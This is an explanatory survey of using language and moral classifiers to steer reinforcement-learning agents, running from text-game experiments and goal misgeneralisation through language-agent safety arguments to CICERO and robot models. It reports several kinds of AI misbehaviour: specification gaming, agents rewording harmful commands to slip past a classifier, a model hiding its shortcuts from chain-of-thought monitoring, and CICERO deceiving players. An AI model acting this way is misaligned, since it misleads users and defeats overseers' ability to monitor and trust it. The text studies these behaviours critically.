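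| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |
| Join the team meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | +0.090 |
| Avoid the team meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | +0.148 |
| Ask the informant | 0.333 | 0.294 | +0.039 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Get the robber to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |

The classifier rated asking the informant above beating him, but it also rated shooting the robbers above getting them to surrender, and skipping the meeting above joining it. Helping a customer scored barely higher than stamping a form. Walking in any of the four directions scored as improper on average, and the clerk has to walk to find forms. The policy-shaped clerk may have helped more and stamped less partly because the classifier discouraged it from leaving the room.

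The wording of the descriptions affected behaviour too. The researchers gave an agent in Superhero World each of the three sets of descriptions separately, keeping the world and the task reward the same. The agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions with two of the sets and mixed peaceful and violent ones with the third.

The measure of good behaviour is also loose. The researchers counted an action as normative if it was not needed for the shortest solution and didn't cause the task to fail. Taken literally, this definition would include making fun of a teammate in Playground World. The experiment shows that a text classifier can change what a reward-trained agent does, but it is weak evidence that the change was a moral improvement.

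### Twenty-five adventure games

Later the same year, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger test, using 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s, with 1,838 locations in total. A player types commands such as "open the window" and reads what happens. Over six months, a team of students read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marked every morally significant event. They recorded whether it was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was from 1 to 3, with trespassing as 1, theft as 2 and murder as 3.

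These games often reward bad behaviour. When the researchers followed expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. In one game, killing a lizard gruesomely earns points. In another scene, helping an old man earns nothing, so an agent trained only on the score would have no incentive to help him.

The basic agent, CALM, already contains a language model, GPT-2, which proposes a set of commands for each situation. CALM's developers trained GPT-2 further on records of people playing other text games. A second network learns by RL to estimate each command's *task value* Q, the future reward the agent can expect after choosing it. The agent then picks a command at random with probability proportional to exp(Q), so it strongly favours higher values.

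Hendrycks and colleagues added a moral classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on everyday moral judgements from the ETHICS benchmark. It reads each command as a sentence beginning with "I", such as "I open the window", and gives it an immorality score f. If the score is above a threshold τ, the agent subtracts a penalty γ from the command's task value:

Q′(a) = Q(a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ].

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set τ to 0.39 and γ to 10.

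This table uses the pharmacy robot as a simple example. The task values and moral scores are invented, but the threshold and penalty come from the study.

| | Wait in line | Push past the old man |
|---|---|---|
| Task value Q | 2 | 5 |
| Probability without the classifier | 5% | 95% |
| Immorality score f | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Above the threshold of 0.39? | No | Yes |
| Penalty | 0 | 10 |
| Adjusted value Q′ | 2 | −5 |
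| Probability with the classifier | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A penalty of 10 acts like a strong prior against the flagged action, dividing its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. The robot would then be more likely than not to push only if pushing had a task advantage of more than 10. With a penalty of 2, it would still push 73% of the time. The size of the penalty makes no difference if the classifier misses the action. If the command were "slip past the old man" and the classifier scored it 0.35, the robot would push 95% of the time, as before.

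Hendrycks and colleagues tested each agent from five starting points in every game. Immorality is the total seriousness of the harm the agent did to others in one attempt, and completion is the share of the remaining points it earned. The "perfect" versions in this table use the students' labels instead of the classifier.

| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's proposals | 2.75 | 0.88% |
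| CALM, no moral signal | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM, classifier lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| CALM, classifier shapes the policy | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM, perfect labels lower the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| CALM, perfect labels shape the policy | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the classifier cut immorality by 39%, with almost no loss of points. (The text of the paper gives the reduction as 64% in one place, but its tables support 39%.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but about half of the total reduction came from two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, so the typical reduction was smaller than the average.

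Policy shaping also worked better than changing the reward, most clearly with perfect labels. An agent that loses 0.5 points for each immoral act has to commit some before it can learn about the penalty, and may still gain more from them than it loses. Policy shaping applies the penalty before the agent acts, and the shaped agent behaved better than plain CALM at every stage of training, as expected of a prior. However, a reward penalty can take into account what happened after the action.

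In the earlier terms, the main difficulty here was identification, while adoption was fairly easy because the researchers forced it from outside. Under the same rule, perfect labels removed nearly all of the immorality, and the classifier removed about two-fifths as much. The classifier scored only 63.4% on a hard test of everyday moral questions, and its input included the command but not the scene. "I open the window" was therefore the same input whether the window belonged to the player or to a stranger.

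The comparison also gives a rough measure of the effort saved. A team spent six months labelling the games by hand, whereas the classifier came from moral judgements that people had already written for other purposes. It delivered about 40% of the benefit of the hand labels with very little extra work, although the researchers used some of those labels to choose the threshold.

All the trained agents earned less than 4% of the available points. At that level of play, they rarely have to choose between harming somebody and getting further. The expert walkthroughs avoid needless harm and still score 14.12 for immorality, so finishing these games requires some bad behaviour. A competent agent with the same classifier would either have to give up far more points or have far more reason to use harmful actions that the classifier misses.

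### Changing which actions the agent considers

An agent that chooses from suggested commands can't steal if stealing is never suggested. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used this idea in an agent for the same 25 games. Their moral model was Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. Running Delphi at every step would have been too slow, so they used it once, in advance, to train the small GPT-2 model that proposes commands.

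That model learned from records of people and expert programs playing other games. Delphi first estimated the probability that each recorded action was bad, given its scene. The researchers then weighted each example in proportion to 1 − P(bad), so an action with a 90% chance of being bad counted for a tenth as much in training as a harmless one. After that, the agent learned from the game's reward alone, choosing among proposals that already leaned towards decent behaviour.

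The new agent, GALAD, averaged 1.26 for harm and completed 3.76% of the games, compared with 1.48 and 3.39% for the policy-shaped agent of Hendrycks and colleagues. (This harm score includes harm to the agent itself and ignores how serious the harm is, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the previous table.) The paper's headline figure is a 25% reduction in harm *per percentage point of progress*, while harm itself fell by 15%.

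One comparison agent shows that human data can also make behaviour worse. It used policy shaping with the original moral classifier, but it learned to propose actions from the larger set of game records that GALAD used, without Delphi's weighting. Its harm score was 2.16, 46% higher than with the smaller set. The extra records made the agent better at suggesting actions that work in adventure games, and some of those actions, such as burglary, are harmful. GALAD learned from the same records with the weighting and did 42% less harm than this agent, but part of that difference may be because Delphi was a larger and better-trained moral model than the classifier it replaced.

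Adding policy shaping to GALAD gave a slightly worse harm score of 1.33. Penalising its reward instead gave a score of 1.53 and cut completion to 2.45%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to decide what an agent should consider before RL begins than to balance two aims during training.

They also checked the students' labels by showing other people 210 labelled scenes, each with the fifteen moves before it. These people agreed with the labels on whether an action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time. The labels ignored context by design, so breaking into a house counted as bad whatever the reason. The earlier study's "perfect" agent was therefore perfect only by the standard of those labels.

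### A conscience added after training

The policy penalty and the filtered proposals both have to be in place while the agent learns. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead steered the choices of agents that had already learned to maximise points.

They used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks from a list of actions. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for wrongdoing (such as deception, theft and killing), lost well-being and gains in power. Power covers money, physical impact, social influence and effects on people's well-being. To score an agent, researchers total these events over a playthrough and express the total as a percentage of the average for an agent that acts at random, so a score of 162 for violations means 62% more wrongdoing than random play. They report points as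 a percentage of those available in the game.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of behaviour and mixed its preferences with those of the finished agent:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_classifier(a).

Here α sets the classifier's influence, from 0, where the original agent chooses every action, to 1, where the classifier does. Mixing the two restrains the agent less than a large penalty would. If the original agent would push past the old man 95% of the time, the combined agent at α = 0.5 will still do so at least 47.5% of the time, however low the classifier ranks that action.

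The researchers ran the agents on ten of the games. The "conscience" agent in the table comes from the benchmark's creators and applies a penalty during training, much as in the Jiminy Cricket experiment.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| RL, points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| RL with a conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| RL steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
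| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Small language model (Llama 2 7B) | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Same model, told to behave morally | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering an agent after training leads to more ethical behaviour than using the conscience during training. Steering had only a small advantage on total violations, however, and it lowered the score far more. The agent steered at α = 0.5 kept about half of the original agent's points, while the conscience agent kept 93%. Some of the improvement may come from worse play. Half of the steered agent's preferences come from a classifier that does not take winning into account, and mixing in random choices should also move both points and violations towards the random agent's scores.

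That can't be the whole explanation, because several kinds of wrongdoing fell well below the random level when the researchers targeted them. At α = 0.5, deception fell to 79 and intending harm to 75. With the classifier in full control, killing fell to 50. Steering also lets a user choose which behaviour to reduce without retraining the agent, but reducing one can increase another. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because many scenes offer lying as the alternative to killing.

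The results varied widely between games. The points-only agent's killing score averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190, and the reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and money-seeking were not statistically significant. The classifiers also raised many false alarms. The benchmark has nearly 100 positive examples of killing and almost 20,000 negative ones, so even a classifier that is right over 90% of the time will flag far more innocent actions than killings. Because the classifiers learned from labelled scenes in other MACHIAVELLI games, the study shows less about moral knowledge from ordinary text than the Jiminy Cricket experiment does.

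The same steering can also make agents behave worse. When the researchers set the classifiers to favour wrongdoing in the conscience-trained agents, deception rose from 98 to 162 at α = 0.8 and killing rose from 102 to 163. Ammanabrolu and colleagues had likewise flipped Delphi's signal and produced a more harmful agent. A moral classifier makes good and bad behaviour easier to specify by the same amount. The designer's choice of standard matters just as much when the language model is itself the agent. *MoralReason* (2025), for example, describes using RL to train such agents on 680 ambiguous scenarios to follow utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics.

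### From descriptions to actions

In all of these games, the agent's actions are already described in words. A pharmacy robot acts through motor commands, so something must translate a movement of its arm into "I push past the old man" before a text classifier can flag it. The same movement could also be described as "I move towards the counter", which is equally true. The Superhero World result shows that this choice of words can decide how an agent behaves.

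The Jiminy Cricket experiments isolate the effect of adding *moral* knowledge to an agent that already uses language. They don't compare an agent with human text to one without it, because GPT-2 proposes the commands in every version of CALM, including the one with no moral signal. That version was only 14% more immoral than random choice among the same proposals, so most of the harm was already present in GPT-2's suggestions.

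An agent can also learn to satisfy the classifier instead of the norm behind it, which would be another case of specification gaming. The games make this easy because they accept different verbs for the same action. If the classifier flags "take the necklace" but not "carry the necklace", the agent can steal it with the second command and earn the same points. The agent can learn this without being taught to deceive, because it chooses the command with the highest adjusted value, and harmful commands that the classifier misses are not penalized.

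Hendrycks and colleagues would have caught this kind of theft in their evaluation, because their harm score is based on what happens in the game, not on the classifier. Such theft may account for some of the 1.90 that remained after shaping. The risk should grow with the agent's ability. An agent that completes 4% of a game has little chance to find gaps in the classifier, while one that plays well and trains for longer will try many more wordings. Improving the classifier helps, but a separate classifier has to keep up with every improvement in the agent.

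## Agents that take their goals in language

The text-adventure agents took their goal from the game's score, and the classifier only restrained them. A person could instead state the goal in a sentence, such as "Fetch my prescription, and wait your turn". But a learning algorithm can't maximise a sentence, so the designer needs a way to turn the words into behaviour.

### From a sentence to a goal

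A *language-conditioned policy* takes an instruction as one of its inputs. A network turns the instruction into a list of numbers, and the policy chooses an action based on those numbers and what it observes. During training, the designer gives the policy many instructions and rewards it for carrying them out. The policy learns to use a phrase only if the phrase changes which actions earn reward. If every training errand took place in an empty shop, "wait your turn" would make no difference, and the policy could learn to ignore it. Pretraining the network on text helps the policy follow new wordings, since "don't jump the queue" will get similar numbers to "wait your turn", but this doesn't help if the policy has never learned to wait.

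A language model can also turn the sentence into a reward. It might write a short program that gives ten points for delivering the medicine and takes away five for each person overtaken, or it might score the agent's conduct directly. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) describes two earlier systems that score conduct directly. MineDojo compares video clips from the game Minecraft with a description of the task, and rewards the agent when the two match. In the other system, a language model judges qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as fairness. This works only in short, simple tasks, because the model has to follow the whole game to judge it. In both systems the agent still learns by RL, so it can exploit mistakes in the reward, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

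In a *language agent*, the language model itself reads the goal, makes a plan and chooses the actions. The goal remains a sentence throughout, and the user can change it without new training.

### Telling an agent which convention to use

Hu and Sadigh's own method, instructRL, uses the instruction to create a prior over actions, and the agent learns the rest from the game's reward. They first tried it in Say-Select, a small game with five balls and two players, Alice and Bob. Some balls are worth +1 and the rest −1. Alice can see the values but can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see them, and either picks up a ball or ends the game. After Bob picks up a ball, it goes back on the table, now worth −1.

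People would naturally have Bob take whichever ball Alice names and stop when she repeats a number. But many other codes score just as well, and ordinary RL produced different ones in different training runs.

The researchers gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". A program put this into a prompt with Alice's latest number, ending with the words "So I should select". GPT-J, a fairly small language model, then gave a probability p to each possible continuation. Bob chooses the action a with the highest value of

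Q(a) + λ · log p(a),

where Q(a) is the future reward Bob can expect after that action. This is also the most probable action under the anchored-policy formula, with the language model's suggestions as the original policy and λ in place of β.

If, for illustration, GPT-J gives the matching ball a probability of 0.9 and quitting 0.02, then with λ at 0.25, as in the experiment, the prior favors the matching ball by 0.25 × ln(0.9/0.02), or about 0.95 points. That is more than enough to decide between codes that score equally well. But picking up a bad ball loses a full point, so Bob can still learn to quit from the reward. All ten training runs reached the natural code, including the rule about stopping, which was not in the instruction and which GPT-J could not infer.

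Hanabi is a much harder test. In this cooperative card game, two players try to play cards of five colours, each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, so they rely on hints about colour or number. Hints are limited, and the same hint may mean "play this card" or "save this card for later". Experienced players often use colour hints for playing and number hints for saving, but the reverse works equally well if both players use it.

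Hu and Sadigh trained one agent with an instruction for the colour convention and another with the same instruction reversed. For each possible action, they gave GPT-3.5 the instruction and the partner's last move and asked whether to take the action. The prior made actions that got a "yes" more likely than those that got a "no". The prompts left out the rules and the rest of the position, so GPT-3.5 could not have played the game itself. Its answers cost about $200 for the whole project.

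The instructions changed the agents' convention but barely affected their scores. The two instructed agents averaged 23.8 and 23.9 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 24.0 for an uninstructed agent. The uninstructed agent used both kinds of hint to mean "play", while each instructed agent relied mostly on the kind its instruction specified. Ten people then played one game with each of three agents.

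| Agent | Average score out of 25 | Games lost by playing three wrong cards |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, but the person had not seen the instruction | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, and the person had seen the instruction | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

The agents were no easier to play with until people knew what the instruction was. Much of the benefit of language therefore came from informing the human partner. The experiment doesn't show whether a written description of the uninstructed agent's habits would have helped as much, and ten players is a small sample.

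The instruction also had to be present during training. When the researchers added the language model's prior to an already trained agent, the agent played worse with copies of itself and coordinated hardly any better with the instructed agents. Anyone who wanted a different convention would need to retrain the agent. Like the moral classifiers, the method needs a description in words for every action.

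### Goal misgeneralisation

A correct reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns, just as Hanabi's correct reward did not determine which convention the agents would use. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent trained with a correct reward remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It could still deal with the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was using it to move right rather than to get the coin.

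In every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. Adding more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished these goals, just as adding more ratings would not distinguish "what is good for people" from "what raters approve of". The outcome depended on which goal the network learned more easily, and going right appears to be easier.

Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%. The difference could have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

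More varied training helps a great deal in this game. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But the designer has to know which two things to separate. An agent that had to find a piece of cheese in a maze kept using the cheese's usual corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

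Some ambiguities have no obvious right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never indicated whether colour or shape mattered, but a designer could have specified which one in a few words.

### The case for language agents

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make this advantage central to a broader argument about safety in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, which compares language agents with agents that learn their goals from reward. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each resident has a written backstory and goals. A program records the resident's observations as sentences, and a language model picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions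 from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for election and spent the day asking the neighbours for votes.

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, this design eases three problems. The first is reward misspecification, or choosing a bad reward, which led a robot arm to flip the red Lego block instead of stacking it. A language agent told to put the red block on top of the blue one wouldn't treat flipping it as success, so nobody would have to express stacking as a formula.

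They make a similar argument about goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A language agent told to open chests could work out that it needs only one key per chest.

Finally, the agent's goals, beliefs and plans are in English, so people can read them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model's internal workings remain obscure. They compare the agent to people, whose neurons are just as hard to interpret but whose reasons for acting we can usually understand.

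The argument about chests is persuasive because it depends on ordinary knowledge about keys, which a pretrained model has and an agent starting from random weights lacks. However, understanding an instruction only identifies the goal, and the agent must also act on it. Language models can also misgeneralise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite a case in which InstructGPT explained how to steal without getting caught. Its training was meant to produce helpful answers to harmless questions, but the model seems to have learned to be helpful even when the question was harmful.

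### How much safer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the possible benefit with an estimate by another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, of the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They understand AGI as an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans with a wide range of goals. Carlsmith divides the risk into steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the first three probabilities, using two interpretations of how much language agents help.

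| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is much harder to build AGI that is unlikely to seek power than AGI that lacks this safeguard | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems encounter inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
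| All four (the product) | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

The multiplication is right, but no experiment supports the size of the reductions. The philosophers chose these numbers to quantify phrases like "very substantially". They conclude that the risk falls by roughly a factor of ten, but in their two examples it falls by factors of about 200 and 5.

The reductions also depend on one another. The third step becomes less likely because people can read an agent's plans and disable it in time. If the plans turn out to be unreliable and its probability stays at 0.40, the total in the large-reductions column rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. If we discovered that an agent's written goals don't control its behaviour, we would also have reason to raise the first two probabilities.

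Another doubtful assumption is that developers will build AGI as language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their figures account for the chance that developers won't, but their lowest figure, 0.05%, is possible only if that chance is very small. If other kinds of AGI carry Carlsmith's 10% risk, the chance of developers building one of them can be at most 0.5%. For the 1.9% figure, it can be up to 19%.

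### Objections and replies

One objection is that the language model might have goals of its own. In the philosophers' example, it could write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly served another purpose. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, and any long-term scheme would have to be in the agent's memory, where people could read it. As extra protection, an older model could check each plan, or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model agreed.

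These replies suit an agent built around a model that has only learned to answer questions. They are weaker if developers use RL to train the model for the agent's job, since it would then learn how its answers lead to actions and rewards. It might also recognise its situation from a prompt full of its own earlier attempts. It wouldn't need to store a secret plan if it could work out the same plan again each time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and suggest adding RL for narrow skills. Developers have gone further with models such as DeepSeek-R1, using long RL training to shape the reasoning itself.

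The sentences an agent stores may also not mean what they appear to mean. Somebody could write an agent that saves the opposite of each task and reverses it before acting, so that the note "Do not write a poem" would make it write one. The philosophers answer that anyone who knows the agent's design can translate the note correctly. That works when the rule is a few lines of code, but the language model also interprets each sentence, and the way it does so is encoded in billions of weights.

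Unfamiliar situations are another problem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent mining the seabed, out of contact with people, when it discovers intelligent life that the mining harms. They concede that the agent might keep mining, but point out that a human might too. This is a fair reply if the aim is to match human conduct, but the agent's instruction still doesn't cover how to treat creatures that nobody knew existed.

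Even if language agents do what people tell them, some people will tell them to do harm. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, argues that making AI easier to align could increase the overall danger by helping malicious users. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is serious and that there may be a trade-off, but disputes Yum's conclusion. Yum weighs benefits such as cancer detection against harms such as surveillance and cyberattacks. Kirk-Giannini objects that most of these would arrive with or without progress on alignment, so the comparison should depend on how much alignment changes the likelihood of each. Yum also omits from the list of harms the loss of control that alignment is meant to prevent, and gives mostly harmless examples of misaligned AI, such as software that mistranslates a name.

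Kirk-Giannini's reply shows a gap in Yum's argument, but it doesn't establish that misuse would grow by less than accidents would shrink. That balance depends partly on who controls the agents, because a pharmacy robot that follows English instructions perfectly will wait its turn or rob the till, depending on what its owner tells it to do.

### Does the written reasoning match the action?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss evidence that models can give misleading reasons. In experiments by other researchers, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes changed their answers to fit a hint in the prompt, then gave reasons that didn't mention the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent wouldn't receive such hints, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

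A result from October 2026 is harder to dismiss because the problem came from training rather than from a hint. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut here means getting a high score without solving the task properly, which is a form of specification gaming.

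*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main findings. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by the 26% increase, 126 at the end. The number that appeared in its written reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would rise from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring it through that reasoning would see slightly fewer shortcuts, although the model was taking more.

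In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

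Written reasoning was still useful here. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, whereas an agent like the one in CoinRun produces no reasoning to read. But readability depends on how developers train the model, and they can damage it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake affecting about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.)

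Developers may also make a model's reasoning harder to read in order to make the model more capable. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence. A model's written plan can reveal less of its reasoning as more of that reasoning happens this way.

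### CICERO and honesty

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test of whether words match actions, because players can gain by lying. In 2022, Meta announced CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy and talks to the other players. CICERO, described in the journal Science, combines a language model with a strategic planner. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what every player will do, and chooses CICERO's moves. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, then writes messages consistent with those moves. In 40 online games, CICERO's average score was more than twice that of its human opponents.

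CICERO's makers wanted it to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. They said it never intentionally betrayed anyone, because its messages matched its plans when it sent them. But it could change its plans later, so a promise that was sincere when made might no longer hold by the next turn.

Critics dispute even the narrower claim. In a survey of AI deception, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein (who also argued for language agents) and colleagues describe a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on a plan to get into the North Sea at England's expense. CICERO then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England trusted this promise, CICERO told Germany that it was ready to attack. This looks like coordinated deception rather than a change of mind.

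In another exchange, CICERO went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This lie had no obvious strategic purpose. A human player might give the same sort of excuse, and a model trained to predict human messages can produce it without any reason to deceive.

CICERO learned from human conversation how to make promises, but it did not learn to keep them reliably. Diplomacy players lie, so their messages are poor training data for honesty. CICERO's limited honesty came largely from the link its makers built between its messages and its planned moves, and the planner still chose moves to win.

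*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that CICERO wins most of its games but finds that it has not mastered communication or persuasion. The paper argues that to master Diplomacy, a system would need to keep its words consistent with its actions. It would also need to deceive through communication, so playing well is a different goal from being honest. DORA learned without human data but can't send messages, so comparing it with CICERO can't show whether human conversation made CICERO more or less honest.

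## Robots and the step from words to physical action

CICERO's messages and moves could both be written as orders on the same map, so its makers could check one against the other. A robot's movements don't come with a description that can be checked against its words in this way. Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the table while Anna is still eating. Most people would take the empty dishes and leave Anna's plate. A language model can probably give the same answer if asked, but the robot's motors need positions, speeds and forces many times a second, and knowledge of table manners helps Anna only if it changes those numbers.

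### From the request to the arm

An early design let a language model choose from a fixed list of skills. The best-known example is SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022. Each skill had a short description, such as "pick up the plate", and the language model estimated how well each description fitted the request as the next step. A second network used the camera image to estimate how likely each skill was to succeed. The robot multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, then repeated the process for the next step.

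At Anna's table, the first step might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Skill | Fits the request | Likely to succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the plate | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Pick up the glass | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Wait | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The robot takes Anna's plate. SayCan's language model received the request and the steps so far, but no picture, so it had no information that Anna was still eating. The second network received the picture but had learned only to predict whether a skill would work. If somebody added "Anna is still eating from the plate" to the prompt, the language model's score for taking the plate might fall to 0.05, and the robot would take the glass instead. The model had already learned the norm against taking a plate from someone who is eating, but its prompt lacked the fact that made the norm relevant.

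A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) has no list of skills. Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further to imitate recorded robot demonstrations (*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, 2026). At each step, the VLA takes in the instruction, recent camera images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The model could learn the norm about Anna's plate from the internet text, or from demonstrations in which the human operators left people's food alone. The robot may still fail to apply the norm if every demonstration shows a table with nobody sitting at it, or if the further training overwrites what the model learned earlier.

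Other controllers learn without language, as the self-play driving agents did. They are trained by RL in a simulator or by copying human demonstrations. The controller receives only images and joint positions, though its designer may call the task "clearing the table". It will leave Anna's plate alone only if the reward penalises taking it or the demonstrations show people waiting.

Many recent robots combine a model that reasons in words with another that moves the arms. Google DeepMind (2025) released such a pair. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 analyzes the scene and writes a detailed plan, which the action model carries out. The planner can see Anna and write "leave the plate for now", but the action model still has to follow that sentence. Developers can also use a general-purpose model with no robot-specific training to control a robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Claude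 plays robotics* with several robots, including a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. They gave the models several kinds of control, from high-level instructions to direct motor commands.

### What robot training does to language knowledge

Training on robot demonstrations can damage abilities a vision-language model already had, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a mismatch between the internet data the model was first trained on and the robot data used later. They report that learning to produce actions often weakens the model's reasoning and its understanding of images and text, which makes the robot worse at following instructions and handling new scenes. The problem persists in late 2026; *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) still describes vision-language-action models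 as largely losing their original vision-language abilities.

*MAPS* (2025) reviews earlier work on what goes wrong. In one case, the part of the network that processes images stopped representing depth in detail. Another group found that VLAs became oversensitive to the phrasing of instructions, which suggests they had learned the form of the words rather than the meaning. A robot with this problem might leave Anna's plate when told "don't take plates people are using" but remove it when told "let people finish".

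A VLA can also learn to ignore the instruction, just as a policy trained only on errands in empty shops could ignore "wait your turn". *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) traces this to an imbalance in the training data that encourages the model to predict actions mainly from what it sees. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Write v for the camera image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Then

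π(a | v, ℓ) = π(a | v) · P(ℓ | v, a) / P(ℓ | v).

Suppose every training scene with a dirty plate came with the instruction "clear the table". The image then determines the instruction, so both probabilities involving ℓ on the right equal 1, and the policy reduces to π(a | v), which depends only on the image. If someone later adds "but wait until Anna has finished", the robot may still take the plate before she has.

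*Bring Back Language to Actions* compares several remedies that researchers have tried. Freezing the vision-language model and training only a small action module protects the original knowledge but limits how well the model can adapt to controlling a robot. Mixing text tasks into the robot training also helps, but requires large-scale training to recover knowledge the model had at the start. The paper's own method merges the weights of the two models after training, without training either one further. Hancock and colleagues instead describe the robot's low-level actions in ordinary language, so the new data looks more like the old. They can then train a small set of added weights and leave the original model nearly unchanged.

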